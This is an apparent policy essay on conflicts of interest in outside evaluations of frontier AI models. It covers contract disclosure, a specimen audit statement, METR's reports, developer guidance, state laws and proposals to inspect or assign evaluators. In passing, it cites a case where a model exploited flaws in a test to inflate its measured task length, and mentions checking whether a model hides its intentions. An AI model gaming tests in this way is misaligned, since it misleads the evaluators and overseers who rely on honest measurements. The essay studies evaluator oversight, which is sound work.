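- State what the evaluator did about the conflict, and let readers check it where possible. This gives them a reason to treat a well-protected report differently from a poorly protected one.
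- Have someone without ties to the developer check the judgment calls, since people who have disclosed a conflict may feel freer to act on it.
- Repeat the warning next to the conclusion it affects. METR tried to do this in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where it marked the places in which non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

These rules are inferences from laboratory tasks and invented drug trials. Nobody appears to have tested how people interpret disclosures in AI evaluations, although the experiment would be cheap. A researcher could show policymakers the same safety report with different disclosures of its contract terms and ask how much they trust each conclusion.

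### How much of the contract to publish

An evaluator can disclose its contract at four levels of detail:

| Level | What readers learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| That a contract exists | The developer and evaluator had an agreement | Whether the developer could change or block the report |
| A summary | The main terms, in the evaluator's words | Whether the summary left out an exception |
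| The operative clauses | The exact wording on payment, access, publication and exit | Terms on other subjects, such as liability |
| The full text | Everything in the written contract | Informal understandings and how the parties behaved |

Disclosing only that a contract exists is not enough, because readers can't do much with that information. For example, Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that outside evaluators "including Frontier Design and METR" had tested the model before release. That sentence makes the testing sound independent but gives readers no way to judge how independent it was.

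A summary is much more useful, but two honest people can summarise the same arrangement differently. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one could accurately write that OpenAI had informally agreed to check only for secrets, and the other that OpenAI could block conclusions about risk. METR disclosed both facts, but an evaluator that wanted to look independent could have disclosed only the first.

Publishing the operative clauses solves this problem with little extra work. They would probably fill a page or two, and most of the wording would be the same in every contract with a given developer. Publishing the full text adds less, because few readers will study the clauses on insurance, and it may reveal security arrangements that would help an attacker. The evaluator can show the full text in confidence to whoever checks whether it follows its policy.

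Most evaluators would do best to put a short summary of the contract terms at the top of each report and the operative clauses in an appendix. Most policymakers will see only the summary. Experts told Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (*Audit Cards*, 2025) that policymakers are short of time and technical knowledge and often read evaluation reports only at a high level.

### A specimen statement

An audit card is a structured account of how an evaluation was done. Evaluators can publish it separately or include it in a report. Staufer and colleagues designed the format after surveying 25 earlier works on AI evaluation. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. In the integrity section, evaluators describe how the developer selected and paid them, what ties they had to the developer,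 and what limits the contract placed on them.

Evaluators used to disclose very little of this. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each report 0 to 2 points per feature. Integrity averaged 0.15, the lowest of any feature. Only three reports, all written by developers, earned a point. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero. The scoring was coarse and measured only what the reports disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluation lacked integrity.

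The sample below uses the audit card's questions on access, integrity and review. It also includes the value of free tokens and the right to leave early, which the checklist does not specifically cover. The evaluator, the developer and all the figures are invented.

> Developer A approached us for this work, and we do not know whether it considered other evaluators. It has never paid us, but it gave us tokens worth about $90,000 at list price for this test and, over the past year, another $40,000 worth for writing software. We tested the release version and a version without safeguards for 12 working days, from 3 to 18 March, though we had asked for 20. Developer A refused our request for the model's raw reasoning, so we could not check whether the model was hiding its intentions. Developer A could not block this report. It saw a draft seven days before publication, and we corrected two factual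 errors that it pointed out, both listed in the appendix. It also removed three passages. Two describe training methods and do not affect our conclusions. The third contains our main evidence for conclusion 4, on monitoring, so readers cannot check that conclusion for themselves. Developer A could have withdrawn without public notice until 10 March, when we shared our first results. After that, we could have announced its withdrawal. Two of our seven authors used to work at Developer A. One of them still owns shares in it and took no part in scoring the results or writing the conclusions. The appendix contains the exact clauses on payment, access, publication and exit.

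Several of these entries explain how a restriction affected the report. Without this, readers of the entry on access would learn that Developer A had refused a request, but not that the refusal left a particular question unanswered. The entry on personal ties gives numbers without names, which protects the authors' privacy. Staufer and colleagues likewise suggest that evaluators can anonymise and aggregate information about their backgrounds.

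Staufer and colleagues warn that thorough reporting takes time, which is especially hard on small organisations. This statement would take perhaps a few hours to prepare if the evaluator had kept records during the test, and much longer if it had to reconstruct them. The bigger problem is that readers can't verify most of the statement. For instance, they have to trust the evaluator's figure for free tokens unless the developer confirms it or someone inspects the records.

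### METR's statements on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

METR goes further than most evaluators by opening its reports with a note on independence. The table compares two of these reports with the specimen. For Claude Opus 5.5, "not in the note" means that the item is missing from the main text of the opening note, where readers would look first.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
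|---|---|---|
| Payment | Not stated | Unpaid agreement |
| Value of free tokens | Not stated | Not in the note |
| Access | Lists the model versions and documents; gives no dates or number of days | API access over 10 business days |
| Approval | OpenAI had to review and approve the post | Anthropic could review and edit the text; METR signed off on the final version |
| Changes or redactions | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone; other changes not listed | Anthropic's changes not in the note |
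| Exit rights | Not stated | Not in the note |
| Personal ties | Not stated | Not in the note |

The note on GPT-5.6 Sol explains the approval terms better. METR described what OpenAI could block, what the two sides had informally agreed, and why readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR could also freely publish any part that relied only on information that had since become public. But this explanation, the most important part of the disclosure, is in a footnote that a hurried reader would miss. The main text mentions only that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

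The report on GPT-5.6 Sol also describes METR's access. METR used the final version and a "railfree" one, saw the model's raw reasoning and received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from the *Frontier Risk Report* pilot. But METR did not state how much time it had, so readers can't tell whether it ran out.

The summary for Claude Opus 5.5 fills some of these gaps. METR (2026) said that the agreement was unpaid and that it had 10 business days of access, half the time the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary for substantially new systems. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

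The editing arrangement for Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to interpret. METR drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests). Anthropic could then edit the summary, but METR had to agree to the final text. A right to edit is broader than a right to redact, because an editor can change emphasis and tone as well as remove secrets. Readers would need the original draft or a list of Anthropic's changes to judge how much the editing mattered.

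Some of what these notes omit is available elsewhere. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for any of its evaluations or risk assessments, so it was not paid for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. When a report doesn't mention personal ties, readers still can't tell whether there were none or whether they were mitigated, because METR promises to disclose only unmitigated conflicts. Readers should not have to search a website for this information. One sentence in each report, such as "OpenAI did not pay us, and no author owns its shares" (if true), would answer both questions.

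Such disclosures do reach some readers. *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, an article in Diario TI for a Spanish-speaking business audience, reported that METR had worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review the summary and propose changes. It also included METR's warning that the evaluation had not assessed the model's general alignment. A journalist could report all this in two sentences because METR had put the terms at the top.

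A developer can also omit this information when it cites the work. The executive summary of *System Card* (2026) gives Anthropic's view that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from substituting for its researchers and that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". The statement may well be accurate, but it does not mention Anthropic's editing rights or the 10-day limit. Readers who stop at the executive summary could take METR's preliminary work as independent confirmation of Anthropic's judgment.

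### What OpenAI has published about its terms

OpenAI described its usual terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, a post from November 2025. Testers sign confidentiality agreements so that OpenAI can share non-public information with them. Before they publish, OpenAI reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay testers or cover the cost of using its models, though some decline compensation because of their own policies. OpenAI said that no payment depends on the results.

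A general post like this helps an evaluator that has never negotiated with OpenAI know what to expect. The promise about payment is also valuable, because a journalist or a former tester could expose OpenAI for breaking it, though testers may still hope for more work.

The review for factual accuracy deserves more scrutiny than the review for confidentiality. Letting a developer point out mistakes is good practice, but a developer that must also approve the report could call a conclusion inaccurate because it disagrees with the evaluator's interpretation. METR's informal understanding with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol was narrower, covering only confidentiality and intellectual property. OpenAI could make its general terms safer by stating that testers make the final decision on disputed facts.

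General terms also don't show what happened in a particular evaluation. OpenAI's offer of compensation does not establish whether it is paying Apollo Research for the work announced in November 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI said its standard practice was to let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions, but METR and Redwood had been unable to do so independently in the pilot that ended that August. The practice may have changed, or the pilot may have been an exception. Either way, readers of the pilot's public summary needed the terms of that agreement, because relying on OpenAI's usual practice would have misled them.

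## Who checks that the policy is kept

An evaluator that adopts a conflict-of-interest policy usually also interprets it, grants exceptions and decides whether anyone has broken it. Suppose an evaluator promises that nobody who owns shares in a developer will score that developer's models. In a rushed week, it lets a researcher with $50,000 of shares do the scoring and leaves this out of the report. Unless a colleague speaks up, outsiders will probably never know.

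An evaluator's board, its peers, the developers and the law can each put some pressure on the evaluator to follow its policy. An outside body that chose evaluators and inspected their work could do more, but as of 2026 such a body has only been proposed.

### The evaluator's board

A board can read confidential contracts, question staff and dismiss the chief executive. Readers can do none of these things, so the board is the most likely to catch the researcher in the example. But directors want the organisation to survive, so they have the same reason as its managers to stay on good terms with developers.

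Most of the evaluator's directors should have no ties to a developer or a large donor, and one of them should be responsible for the conflict-of-interest policy. Each year, that director should see the ties staff have declared, every exception and who approved it, the value of the free tokens each developer provided, and the publication clauses in each contract. The evaluator could then publish the number of exceptions without naming anyone.

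American nonprofits also face a modest outside check. On their yearly tax return, Form 990, they must state whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether directors and senior staff must declare their interests each year, and how they enforce the policy. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, and the public can read it. But the law doesn't require a nonprofit to have such a policy, and the form mostly covers insiders who profit from the nonprofit itself. For-profit evaluators, such as Apollo Research's new public benefit corporation, don't file it.

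An evaluator could also pay an accounting firm to check a few reports a year against its policy and publish the result. The evaluator would then be choosing and paying its own checker, which creates a similar but smaller conflict of interest. But the firm would have little room to be lenient, because whether someone owned shares on a given date is a factual question.

### Standards written by evaluators

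AEF-1, a standard from the evaluators' own industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers* page.

AEF-1's guidance of 20 business days shows how much a peer standard can do. Readers can use it to see that SecureBio's test of Astra and METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 were short, but it did not get either evaluator more time, because the developer sets the timetable.

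A standard would have more force if evaluators jointly refused to work below a minimum. Developers that wanted a credible outside report would then have to offer more time. The evaluators would need legal advice first, since competition law restricts agreements among rivals to refuse a customer. They would also have to accept that some models might be released without an outside test.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend a rule on shares from 2025 guidance by Conrad Stosz and others. Anyone who directly owns shares in the assessed company, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the rule sets no minimum shareholding. In the eight-person team discussed earlier, it would keep Priya and Tom out of developer A's assessment entirely, and Chloe out of developer B's. Priya could still score B, A's competitor.

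The AI Evaluator Forum has also outlined minimum conditions for embedded assessments, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Such conditions depend on the developer's cooperation. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic appointed Accenture's Faculty on the same day that researchers published their letter against such business ties, and the letter gave nobody the power to object.

The forum has more influence over its own members. It could require each member to publish how it meets every condition in AEF-1, and expel any that misreport this.

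### Guidance from developers and governments

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report covers three uses of outside assessors: to confirm a developer's own tests, to test its safety claims by different methods, and to supply expertise the developer lacks.

The report lists "independence of judgment" among the characteristics of a good assessment. But in its more detailed account of assessors, independence mostly means separation from the people who built or tested the model. A developer's own staff can do some of the open-ended testing if they are sufficiently separate from those people. The report calls for sustainable ways to fund assessments but sets no rules on fees, gifts, shares or publication, partly because it describes what members do and does not claim to set standards.

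The report also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. That is a sensible way to protect secrets, but an evaluator needs some say in what is necessary. Otherwise, a developer could withhold embarrassing records and still follow the recommendation.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its own guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, on how to design a test and check that the result is valid. For example, OpenAI recommends that evaluators explain the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task, because a poor setup can make a capable model look weak. It also asks those testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own programming tool. There is a good technical reason for this, but evaluators should remain free to use other setups.

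The playbook lists in detail what evaluation reports should contain, such as the budget for each test and the checks for cheating, but the list omits who paid the evaluator and what its contract restricted. OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards. If a standard copied only this list, an evaluator could comply fully without telling readers that the developer had a veto.

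Two months later, governments published guidance for third-party evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. *Best Practice* covers automated tests, in which software grades the model's answers, and sets no rules on conflicts of interest. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most questions specific to AI agents, and how to interpret results, any of which a conflict could easily affect.

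The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also describes a piece in which its Canadian counterpart favours maximum transparency about the purpose and methods of an evaluation, except for details that could help someone cause harm. This would help readers check the work, but they wouldn't learn about the contract from an account of the methods.

Guidance on methods can still limit the effect of a conflict, because it leaves an evaluator less discretion. In an example from OpenAI's playbook, METR initially found that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the figure fell to about six hours. An evaluator that wanted to please someone could report whichever figure that person preferred, unless it had to explain its choice.

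The government network's document describes several practices that would let an inspector see whether an evaluator had changed its scoring after an unwelcome result. Evaluators can agree on their experiments and a draft of the report before they receive the model. They can also set aside some test questions for the final result and keep full records of every run.

Governments are not neutral inspectors of every evaluator, however. Some of them fund METR, so someone else should check whether METR follows its policy.

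### What developers promise

Leading developers' published safety frameworks mention outside evaluators in loose terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes three of them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer could invite no outside evaluators for a year and still claim to have kept such a promise.

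Developers can also set rules for the evaluators they hire. For example, Anthropic could write its requirements on equity and dependence into a contract and end the work if an evaluator broke them.

A developer has little reason to enforce an independence rule against an evaluator whose dependence makes it lenient, and more reason to look for a breach by an evaluator that is about to publish a harsh report. Developers should promise not to offer evaluators shares or side payments, but they should not decide whether an evaluator is independent.

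Developers can more usefully promise to address evaluators' concerns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that each developer make a senior employee accountable for responding to findings, and publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same route could help an evaluator whose company contact was pressing it to soften a report. It would help less if the pressure came from the chief executive. For the worst cases, the paper proposes that evaluators be able to go to a government body.

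### State laws

Illinois has the strictest of the state laws that Kalkar and colleagues review. From 2028, its SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with a section of the law. That section requires them to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Much of the audit will therefore presumably concern whether a developer has followed rules it wrote itself.

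The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" from AI developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law specifies no authority to approve auditors. The developer still picks its auditor and presumably pays it.

Much will depend on how Illinois interprets "financially independent". If a fee for the audit counted as dependence, no paid auditor could qualify, so the phrase probably refers to other ties, such as shares, consulting work or reliance on one client. It is less clear whether free tokens count. An evaluator that takes no fees but uses hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of a developer's tokens each year for its own software could plausibly fail the test.

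California has concentrated on evaluators. Under SB 813, an organisation can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to designate it as an independent verification organisation, but must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Developers still choose whether to be evaluated and by whom, and they normally pay for the evaluation.

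Even a voluntary designation could help. An evaluator that applies has to persuade a state agency that it is independent, which is harder than saying so on its website. Insurers and large customers might also start asking developers for reports from designated evaluators.

Connecticut's HB 5222 creates a pilot programme in which the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems. Companies that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives them a financial reason to look for a lenient evaluator, but they can choose only from those the state has approved.

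Bills that have not passed go further. In Ohio, HB 628 would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if something compromised its independence, which is close to a direct penalty for breaking a conflict-of-interest policy. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an evaluator licensed through the Department of Commerce.

A separate federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would stop developers from suppressing critical reports by threatening to sue. But it would also protect careless evaluators, so the government would have to be willing to revoke their licences.

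### The EU code and the White House accord

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", subject to conditions. The developer still finds the evaluator and presumably pays it. Fortune (2026) reports that some people think the code and the EU's AI Act imply a need for independent auditors.

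Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signed and then ignored the commitment would weaken its evidence of compliance, so the code has more force than an ordinary pledge.

The White House accord of September 2026 is an ordinary pledge with no legal force. Six companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies pick their own auditors and presumably pay them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that endorsing self-regulation in this way risks devaluing independent evaluation.

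The accord and the Illinois law both let developers choose their auditors. After a bad report, a developer under the Illinois law can replace its auditor but must have another audit the following year. Under the accord, a developer could stop having audits altogether, though it would get some bad publicity and might lose the president's goodwill.

### Inspecting the evaluators

The most detailed plan for checking evaluators is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, who now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Its more than 40 other authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so evaluators helped write rules that would apply to them. No author lists a leading AI developer as an affiliation.

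The plan has four main safeguards for independence:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, wait through a cooling-off period.
- The field urgently explores ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

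The plan also grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which outsiders test models with limited access. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all developers of advanced models. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

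Assurance levels would help readers who now see only that a model "passed" outside testing. But the levels describe the strength of the audit, and a thorough auditor can still have a conflict of interest. Higher levels also need deeper access, which can add to the conflict. A report should therefore state both its assurance level and the evaluator's conflicts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an "auditor of auditors" enforce these rules. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed an EU taskforce to vet and review evaluators.

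Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations, describe how inspections could work. The oversight body would examine a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that attracted credible complaints. It would accept each evaluation, ask for corrections or find it seriously deficient. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An evaluator that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its designation.

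An inspector could catch the researcher with $50,000 of shares by comparing the staff's declarations with the record of who scored the results. Even the possibility of an inspection might have persuaded the evaluator to have someone else do the scoring. Having to pay for a second analysis could ruin a small evaluator, so the oversight body should reserve that penalty for faults that affect a conclusion.

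### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

Even with inspections, a developer can still hire a different evaluator next time. Kalkar and colleagues proposed that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a similar one. The Gujarat trial suggests that assigned auditors report more truthfully when someone also checks their work.

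A government could also have a regulator choose the evaluator and the developer pay, without setting up a fund. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. An AI regulator with the same power could use it after a serious incident, or when it doubted a developer's chosen evaluator.

Developers could do something similar voluntarily. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million over six years, to fund the Oversight Board that hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before any contract ends early. A developer could pay its evaluators through such a trust and let the trustees choose them. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Oversight Board still relies on Meta to add money periodically.

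An assigned evaluator also needs access, and a developer that did not choose the evaluator may be slow to cooperate. Kalkar and colleagues would let the developer object to a request and propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would then make a binding decision. If information was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer would be unlikely to get a clean report by withholding records.

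Developers can fairly object that assignment would force them to admit people they had not vetted to systems that contain valuable secrets, and that the administrator might assign someone without the right expertise. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body check evaluators' security and approve each one only for particular kinds of work. With so few qualified evaluators, the administrator might have only one or two candidates for some jobs, so assignment would make less difference at first than it did in Gujarat.

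### What each instrument reaches

The table compares the instruments against the five channels of influence: payment, free tokens, non-public access, personal ties and contract control over publication.

| Instrument | Who picks and pays the evaluator | Channels it reaches | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own policy and board | Developer picks; payment varies | Any that the policy names | The board can discipline staff, but the public may never know |
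| AEF-1 and the guidance by Stosz and others | Developer picks; payment varies | Access (working time); personal ties (shares) | Damage to reputation |
| Frontier Model Forum report, OpenAI playbook, government network's document | Left to the developer | None directly; better methods limit discretion | None |
| Developers' frameworks and rules for evaluators | Developer picks; payment varies | Payment and personal ties, in Anthropic's case | Only the developer can act |
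| Illinois SB 315 | Developer picks and presumably pays | Payment | A developer without a qualifying auditor breaks the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer picks and normally pays, if it wants an evaluation | Independence in general | An evaluator may not get a designation |
| EU code of practice | Developer picks and presumably pays | Independence in general; access | Weaker evidence that the developer complies with the AI Act |
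| White House accord | Developer picks and presumably pays | Independence in general | None in law |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | Standard terms limit shopping; payment unsettled | Payment, access, personal ties | Loss of accreditation |
| Kalkar and colleagues (proposal) | Fund administrator picks and pays, with developers' money | Payment, access, personal ties, publication | Loss of designation |

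None of these instruments appears to require evaluators to publish the value of their free tokens, or to treat tokens for their own work as a gift. None seems to cover donors who own part of a developer, or to ban silent exits. The instruments in force do not guarantee an evaluator access to the next model after it criticises the current one. Until a law or an outside body covers these gaps, the evaluator's own policy must cover them, and only its board can check whether it does.
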